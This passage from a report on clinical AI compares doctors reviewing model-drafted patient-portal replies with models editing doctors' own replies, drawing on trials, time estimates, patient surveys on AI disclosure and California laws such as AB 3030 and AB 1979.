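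The colleague's reply was about the right length but covered only a quarter of what the clinician wanted to say. Gemini covered 43% by writing twice as much. A clinician who finds deleting easy would be better off with Gemini's draft, but one who hates long drafts might prefer the colleague's.

In write-then-edit, the doctor writes the reply and the software edits it, so the software doesn't have to predict what that doctor wants to say. The drawback is that patients continue to get different advice depending on who answers. If one surgeon always warns patients about bleeding and another never does, their replies will still differ after editing.

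### Timing one message

In the cataract experiment, Sharma and colleagues timed doctors who wrote answers or edited GPT-4o's drafts. Their data allow a rough comparison of the workflows, but the other figures below are estimates. A doctor takes about 15 seconds to read a 60-word draft and about eight seconds to read a 30-word edit of their own 15-word answer.

| What the doctor does | Time per message | Basis |
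|---|---|---|
| Accepts the draft unchanged | 21 seconds | Calculated from the averages |
| Edits the draft | 50 seconds | Measured |
| Writes the answer without a model | 52 seconds | Measured |
| Writes the answer and approves the model's edit | 60 seconds | 52 + 8 |
| Reads the draft, rejects it and writes the answer | 67 seconds | 15 + 52 |

Draft-then-review is nearly three times as fast as write-then-edit when the draft is good, and still a little faster when the draft needs changes. Write-then-edit is faster only when the draft is useless, which the doctor can't know without looking at it.

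The average time per message depends on how often doctors use the drafts and whether they read the ones they don't use. Suppose they use 20%, as at NYU, and have to edit all of those. If they read every draft in full, the average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 67, or about 64 seconds, which is slower than write-then-edit. If they can dismiss unwanted drafts instantly, the average falls to 52 seconds, the same as writing without a model. If they could use a draft for every message and usually accepted it unchanged, as in the cataract experiment, the average would be 28 seconds, much faster than write-then-edit.

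Doctors could reduce the difference by writing less. The surgeon could type "No cycling until the six-week visit" in about nine seconds and let the model add the greeting and the sympathy. But the Mayo models added proportionally more facts to replies this short than to longer ones, so the surgeon would have to use some of the time saved to check the edited reply.

The ophthalmologists also spent more time reading and thinking than typing. At 40 words a minute, they would have needed about 22 seconds to type their 15-word answers, which leaves roughly 30 seconds for reading the question and thinking. Yet they needed only 21 seconds in total to read the question, read a draft and accept it. Some of the time saved must therefore be time they would otherwise have spent deciding what to say.

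The write-then-edit estimate is the least certain figure in the table because none of these studies timed clinicians who had a model edit their own replies. Eight seconds is enough to read 30 words once, but a surgeon who compared the two versions closely enough to notice that "may be" had become "is" could easily need three times as long.

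## Whether writing first protects clinical judgement

Writing a reply for a model to edit takes a doctor longer than approving a good draft written by the model, so it needs some other advantage. One proposed advantage is that a doctor who writes first decides independently of the model. This helps patients only if the doctor's own decision is better than the one they would make with the model's help. Researchers have tested this mainly on diagnosis, where experts can score the answers.

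### Asking the model before or after

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose one and proposed next steps. A customised version of GPT-4 also analysed the case, then compared its answers with the physician's. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to consult the model either before forming an opinion or after writing down their own answers.

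| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without a model | 75% |
| Physicians who consulted the model after answering | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the model first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Deciding independently first therefore gave no advantage and may have led to slightly worse decisions.

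The 75% baseline came from the same physicians who answered first, before they consulted the model, so some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Still, after they saw the model's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, which is evidence against leaving the model out.

Anchoring helps when the model is right more often than the doctor, as GPT-4 was on these cases, but it would do harm on questions where the doctor knows more.

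The model was also anchored by the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the model had. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion on a surgeon's reply should therefore have the model assess the patient's message before it receives the reply.

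Write-then-edit, as the Mayo researchers tested it, includes no second opinion. The closest comparison in this trial is the group of physicians who worked without a model and scored 75%.

### When the model does better alone

The trial was a response to an earlier, more discouraging result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to solve similar cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model hardly improved their scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

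The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The last two, if true, would weaken the case for writing first, because a doctor who has typed an answer has already committed to a first impression.

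Later trials were more encouraging. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and physicians without a model did about as well as before. Those who used GPT-4 improved, probably because the software made them compare its reasoning with their own. They were also more used to such tools, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for a patient rather than what was wrong, and those using GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher than those without it.

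The American Medical Association's board member predicted in 2018 that a doctor and a model together would beat the model alone. None of the evidence above shows this. The broadest evidence on the prediction is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

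Combinations showed performance losses on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as writing a text. This seems to favour write-then-edit, in which the doctor makes the decision and the model helps only with the text. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of the models in this field existed. The meta-analysis also gives no reason to leave the decision to the doctor alone if a model makes that decision better.

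### Preserving the doctor's mistakes

A model that edits a doctor's reply without changing its content also preserves the doctor's mistakes. Suppose the cyclist asks his surgeon about riding and mentions a swollen calf in his last sentence. The surgeon, on the thirtieth message of the evening, misses that sentence and types "No cycling until the six-week visit." The model receives the patient's whole message, and a current model would very likely recognise a possible blood clot. But Mayo's refined prompt forbids adding advice, so the model returns a kind, well-written reply about cycling that doesn't mention the calf. The kind tone may even make the patient less likely to call.

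The cost of this restriction grows as models improve. Raters considered about 10% of the unaided answers in the cataract experiment harmful, and a perfect editor would leave that figure unchanged, however good the model behind it became. In draft-then-review, the harm depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often doctors miss it. In the Baltimore and Washington experiment, about 70% of physicians failed to correct each planted error adequately. If both figures held in a real inbox, the two workflows would compare like this:

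| Drafts with a harmful error | Harmful replies, draft-then-review | Harmful replies, write-then-edit with a perfect editor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 10% |
| 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 10% |

The doctor who writes first does better only when more than about one in seven drafts contains a harmful error. Even if better drafts made doctors so complacent that they missed every error, the figure in the last row would rise only to 1%.

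The calculation combines two small experiments and assumes that doctors never make a good draft worse. The 10% also comes from very short answers to general questions, and surgeons may make fewer mistakes with patients they know. The error rate for drafts could be far above one in seven when the model can't see the relevant notes. So a hospital can't use the table to decide which workflow is safer today. The table does show that the case for write-then-edit depends on models staying worse than doctors at deciding what to tell a patient, which they probably won't in the long term.

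A supporter of write-then-edit can reply that responsibility is at least clear, because any mistake is the doctor's own. That matters to a hospital's lawyers and perhaps to patients, but it doesn't help a patient affected by the mistake, such as the man with the swollen calf.

### A model that flags possible errors

Doctors can make the first decision themselves and still use a model's knowledge. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that checks what the clinician has written and flags possible errors without rewriting anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool during ordinary visits.

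Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their original decision. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

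Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in early 2025. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

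Errors were common in both groups. The reported reductions imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. Physicians who rated the same visits agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, so these rates are rough. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

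The tool did little until Penda persuaded its clinicians to pay attention to it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the other group, for whom the software ran silently in the background. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while the other group stayed at 40%. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from it. This is some evidence that a tool that comments on clinicians' work can improve their skills, whereas the World Medical Association worries that delegating tasks to AI will erode them.

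*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that addressed a larger question, whether patients got better. Kenyan and British researchers ran the trial at Penda from April to July 2025, together with three people from Penda who had co-written the first study. Like that study, the trial used GPT-4o.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
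|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Clinicians with the tool | 57 of 106 | 52 of 103 |
| Extra encouragement to use it | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | None |
| Median visit time, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |
| Patients who did badly, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after about a week | 2.2% and 2.0% had a treatment failure within 14 days |

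Neither difference in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the estimated rate was lower with it after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so the trial would have needed over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

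The trial did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the clinicians' notes, as the earlier study had. But clinicians also often ignored good advice, which is the reverse of automation bias. They had kept their independence without always using it well. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

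One of the patients who died in the 2025 study was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had issued several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The death occurred early in the rollout, when the warnings did not always display.

Penda's design would fit easily into write-then-edit. After the surgeon typed the line about cycling, a warning could appear: "The patient reports a swollen calf. The reply does not mention it." The surgeon would decide what to do before the editor improved the wording. This would catch the mistake that a faithful editor preserves, and the surgeon would still have written first. None of these experiments tried it on portal messages. The warnings would have to be rare, because a surgeon who got one for every reply without a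 safety tip would soon dismiss them all.

### Systems that talk to patients themselves

If models are becoming better than doctors at some decisions, a hospital might ask why a doctor should write anything. One objection, now partly out of date, is that the best-known evidence for autonomous systems came from simulations without real patients. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article that argues for AI "teammates" over AI doctors, makes this objection about AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses.

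Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients in Boston chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. A physician watched every conversation live and could interrupt if there was a risk of harm.

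No physician had to stop a conversation. Physicians made a remark to the patient three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, rated its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

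The AMIE study is good evidence that a model can interview patients under supervision, but much weaker evidence that it can advise them alone. None of the 100 conversations needed stopping, which is encouraging but can't rule out an uncommon danger. Even if one conversation in 33 needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The researchers also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and never showed AMIE's treatment plans to patients. The clinicians could read AMIE's conversation before the visit, so their own plans were not fully independent of it.

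In the simulations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, another version of AMIE interviewed patients but had to withhold individual advice until a physician approved it. This is a form of draft-then-review with a much longer interview. Supervising physicians strongly preferred AMIE's consultations to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same rule. The rule probably put these clinicians at a disadvantage, because they normally advise patients as they talk to them.

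Utah's pilot allows Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with human physicians reviewing the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But about three months after the launch in January 2026, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit.

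Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. If physicians disagreed with the remaining 9% of recommendations, the system would have renewed a prescription against a physician's judgement in about six of every 100 requests. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Doctronic also supplied the analysis that rated the early disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. By October 2026 it included pilots by three other companies, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

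The most ambitious plan is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme run by the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ARPA-H has hired three companies to build AI systems that manage patients' heart failure between visits. The systems are meant to answer patients' questions and change some prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. A team at Stanford will build another AI system to monitor them. The companies must apply for authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration within 24 months.

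The programme has targets but no results yet. ARPA-H's *Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the systems to do at least about as well as cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment and empathy. It also limits serious errors to 5% in the first year and 3% in the second. If that means 3% of conversations, a system that answered thirty patients a day could make about one serious error a day and still meet the second-year limit. The fair comparison is with how often tired cardiologists make serious errors in their inboxes, which nobody has measured.

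One of the three companies, Updoc, plans to separate the model's conversation from its clinical authority. The system will check every action the model proposes against rules written by clinicians before carrying it out. Doctors would then make decisions once, for all patients, and the model would explain them to each patient. This keeps some of the appeal of write-then-edit without requiring a doctor to type every reply, although rules can't cover every patient.

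In all of these systems with safety results, a physician still watched the conversation or approved the outcome. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support autonomous replies to portal messages, but it weakens the assumption that a doctor has to supply the medical content.

### From diagnosis to messages

The model's lead over physicians is the finding that applies least well to portal messages. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same history, examination and test results, whereas most portal messages can't be answered without the patient's record. GPT-4's high score on written cases is therefore weak evidence that a model would give the right answer about when this man can ride again. The better ratings that clinicians received for practical plans in Boston support this conclusion.

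The results apply better to messages that contain a new symptom. A swollen calf mentioned at the end of a question about cycling is a small diagnostic problem, and the doctor may be able to recognise it from the patient's words alone. Doctors who edited drafts also made some of their worst mistakes on messages like this. A second opinion from a model would be most useful for these messages and would add little to a reply that confirms an appointment.

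The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also worked more slowly than the ophthalmologists. They spent over ten minutes on each case, long enough to compare two lists of diagnoses and change their minds, while the ophthalmologists spent less than a minute on each answer. At that speed, doctors may accept a draft they see first, or dismiss a criticism they see afterwards, without much thought. Consulting a model in either order could therefore help less when doctors are answering patients' messages.

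Penda's clinical officers also differ from the surgeon in that they see patients of every age with every kind of complaint, and the records suggest that they make many errors a model could find. A surgeon answering questions about an operation they performed should make fewer errors, so a larger share of the model's warnings would be false alarms. A hospital that wants to try the design would do better to start with primary care, where the questions are as varied as Penda's.

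## Patients' reactions and disclosure law

An editing model is worth using only if patients value the new wording. In the Mayo experiment, other models judged how warm the replies were. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked patients for their opinions of replies and tested whether those opinions depended on who patients thought wrote the reply.

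### The Duke survey

In late 2023, the researchers sent surveys to 2,511 members of an advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, nearly all of them current or past patients. Of these, 1,455 responded. Over three weeks, each member received three invented exchanges: a refill request, a question about a medicine's side effect and a question about a scan that might show cancer.

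Physicians wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply had a label naming the doctor as its author, a label naming AI, or no label. The researchers paired replies with labels at random, so some people read GPT-3.5's replies labelled as a doctor's, and others the reverse.

| | Readers satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's replies | 85.0% |
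| Physicians' replies | 75.6% |
| Labelled as the doctor's | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Labelled as AI's | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for the reader felt. Labelling a reply as written by AI rather than by the doctor lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points. The label had about the same effect on both kinds of reply, so GPT-3.5's replies would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction if both were labelled honestly. The researchers expected the label to matter more when the subject was serious, but found no clear evidence that it did.

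Nobody in the survey read an edited reply. GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the physicians', so readers may have been responding to the information as much as the warmth. An editor that follows Mayo's rules can't add information, so it would probably produce only part of the gain. The result also depends on very few texts, since each topic had one reply of each kind. Respondents were older and better educated than nonrespondents, and none of them was actually waiting for scan results.

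### Believing that a machine wrote it

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used a similar design with advice about relationships. In the first experiment, readers rated the AI's advice higher than human advice for overall quality, understanding of the person's feelings and apparent wish to help, regardless of how it was labelled. The researchers had expected an AI label to lower the ratings, because earlier experiments, including those by Yin and colleagues (2024) and Rubin and colleagues (2025), had found a bias against content presented as AI-generated.

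The evidence on labels is therefore mixed, and people's reactions to relationship advice from a stranger are a poor guide to how patients would react to a message from their own surgeon. Patients may want to know that their surgeon personally thought about them, which would make the label matter more.

When a physician writes a reply and a language model edits it, "AI wrote this" would also be the wrong label. In the Duke study, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI's involvement, and a third of them put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was the shortest of the five, which may explain part of its appeal, but it also gives the doctor most of the credit. The ranking doesn't measure how patients would feel about a message that carried the line.

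Duke planned to adopt that wording. It would accurately describe a reply that a doctor wrote and a model edited, but it overstates the doctor's role when the doctor has changed only two words of a model's draft. A hospital that uses write-then-edit can therefore truthfully give patients the disclosure they liked best.

### Whether borrowed warmth is honest

If a language model adds "I know how much you miss riding" to a surgeon's line about cycling, it makes a claim about the surgeon, which is false if the surgeon never thought about the patient's riding. Patients may also read a warm message as a sign that the doctor spent time on them, but warmth is no longer good evidence of that once software can add it without any effort from the doctor.

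The usual defense is that the clinician reads the model's sentence, agrees with it and sends it. People do the same with greeting cards and letters drafted by an assistant, and few recipients feel deceived. A surgeon may care about a patient but lack the time and talent to say so. In that case, the edited reply reflects the surgeon's attitude more accurately than the curt original.

This answer works only when the surgeon reads the sentence and means it. Doctors have often reviewed model drafts poorly, so a surgeon may approve an edit without reading it. The surgeon also can't truthfully adopt some sentences, such as a memory of recovering from an operation the surgeon never had.

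Sympathy added by a language model can be dangerous as well as insincere. If the surgeon misses the cyclist's mention of a swollen calf, the model might still add "I'm sorry your calf is swollen." The cyclist would reasonably conclude that the surgeon had considered the calf and wasn't worried. A curt reply that ignored the calf would at least leave him free to ask again. Mayo's fact check would probably pass the added sentence as mere sympathy, but a surgeon who read the edit carefully might notice the swelling for the first time.

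Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosing AI's involvement because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and because concealing it would add to the power doctors already have over them. They cite the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for notice even when an automated system is only one input to an outcome. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby is less sure that notice helps, because a bare statement that AI was involved tells a patient very little and a full technical explanation may overwhelm them. Hospitals could let each patient choose whether to be told, but Cavalier and colleagues think this would be hard to manage.

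The survey suggests that telling patients about AI use lowers their satisfaction only slightly, which weakens the main argument against telling them. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, says in Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that disclosure "won't alienate patients". The survey didn't measure how patients would react if they found out later that software had written the kindest parts of their doctor's reply.

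### What California's AB 3030 requires

In California, whether patients must be told that AI generated a message depends on whether a clinician has read it. Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The law, reprinted in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to generate written or spoken messages about a patient's health. It does not cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills.

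A message that falls under the law must state that generative AI produced it and explain clearly how to reach a human. The statement must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and come at the start and end of an audio message.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The law firm Morgan Lewis interprets it as requiring review before the message is sent (*California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI*, 2024). The law sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to change anything or keep a record. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, but review by an unlicensed assistant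 would not be enough.

Medical boards deal with physicians who break the law. Facilities and clinics may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024).

### One message under AB 3030

The cyclist asks about his recovery, so any answer concerns his health. The table shows how the law applies to each way of answering him.

| How the surgeon's office answers | Does the reply need a notice? |
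|---|---|
| Write-then-edit, and the surgeon reads the edited reply | No |
| Write-then-edit, and nobody reads the edited reply | Unclear |
| Draft-then-review, and the surgeon reads the draft | No, even if the surgeon changes nothing |
| Draft-then-review, and the surgeon sends the draft unread | Yes |
| Autonomous reply | Yes |

The second row is unclear because AB 3030 defines generative AI but not "generate". *California passes law regulating generative AI use in healthcare*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, emphasises the word "synthetic" in the definition and takes it to mean output the system has created anew. The output of an editor like Mayo's fits that description, since the editor rewrites the whole reply and adds sentences. But the surgeon supplied the advice, so a notice that AI generated the message would understate the surgeon's part. Adding four sentences might make a message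 AI-generated, though correcting a comma surely doesn't, and the law doesn't specify how much editing is enough.

A hospital would be safer assuming that a full rewrite counts as AI-generated. The question matters only if the edited version goes out unread, for example because the software rewrites each reply after the surgeon presses send. The exemption refers to the message that the AI generated, so it probably wouldn't be enough for the surgeon to have read the original line.

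AB 3030 gives hospitals no reason to prefer having a model edit physicians' replies over having physicians review a model's drafts, because a surgeon who glances at a model's draft and sends it owes the patient no more notice than one who wrote the advice personally. Most of the physicians who sent faulty drafts in the Baltimore and Washington experiment would presumably have met the law's standard for review too.

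### Newer laws in California and other states

California has since passed a law, AB 1979, that does distinguish between the workflows, at least indirectly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law does not change AB 3030's notice rule. It requires health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when a "clinical decision support system" informs a patient's care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The term covers AI that produces a recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

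A draft that tells the cyclist when he can ride again arguably contains such a recommendation. An editor that only rewords the surgeon's recommendation probably doesn't make one, although an editor that adds advice might. A tool like Penda's, which warns clinicians about possible errors, would almost certainly fall under the law. The duty is mild, and a hospital that lets surgeons freely ignore drafts may already meet it.

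AB 1979 is much stricter about autonomous replies. It bars health facilities and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Advising a man about exercise after an operation is very likely such a function, so adding a notice would not make the autonomous reply lawful. AI can still send reminders or help patients find information. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that state law already allows only licensed humans to practise medicine. It adds that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients when they use AI, so that duty comes from other laws such as AB 3030.

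Elsewhere, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by mid-2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Most of the laws on clinical care concern therapy. Colorado and Maine, for example, limit therapists to using AI for administrative or supplementary support.

Whether Maine's law lets a therapist send a message edited by AI depends on its wording, which two summaries describe differently. Manatt Health describes the law as forbidding AI to interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which would allow a therapist to send an edited message. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes it as barring therapists from using AI to make therapeutic communications at all, which might not allow this.

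Arizona's law requires consent in advance rather than a notice on each message. Silverboard and colleagues report that, from January 2027, behavioural health professionals there must obtain and document a patient's informed consent before providing services that involve AI. A counsellor who uses a language model to edit messages to clients could need that consent, even if the counsellor reads every word of the edited messages.

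Colorado also passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 that required notifying the people affected. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that exempts health care providers from most of the requirements.

### Who answers for the editor's mistakes

Suppose a surgeon writes to a patient that redness "may be normal healing", and a language model changes this to "is normal healing". The surgeon sends the edited reply, and the patient, who has an infection, seeks help too late.

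The surgeon is the most obvious person to hold responsible for this. The Medical Board of California says that physicians who use AI must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably careful physician in the same situation. A court or medical board would have to decide whether such a physician would have noticed the change.

Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies to the surgeon, the hospital and the company that made the editor. Each may still present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, such as the surgeon for approving the message or the company for making the product that altered it.

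A second bill, AB 2575, would have limited the company's argument by barring the AI's developers and the hospital from claiming that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own liability. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill. The state's medical association was among the groups that opposed it as too broad, even though it would have protected doctors from taking all the blame.

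Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. His stated objection was to a provision that would have had the Labor Commissioner judge disputes about clinical standards. He didn't mention the liability clause (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). The maker of an editor can therefore still argue in California that the surgeon's approval ended its responsibility, though a court may not agree. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had passed by midyear.

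Write-then-edit makes it easier to establish who introduced an error, provided the hospital keeps both versions. The surgeon's original would show that "is" came from the model. It would also show that the surgeon knew the redness might not be normal but approved a message telling the patient it was.
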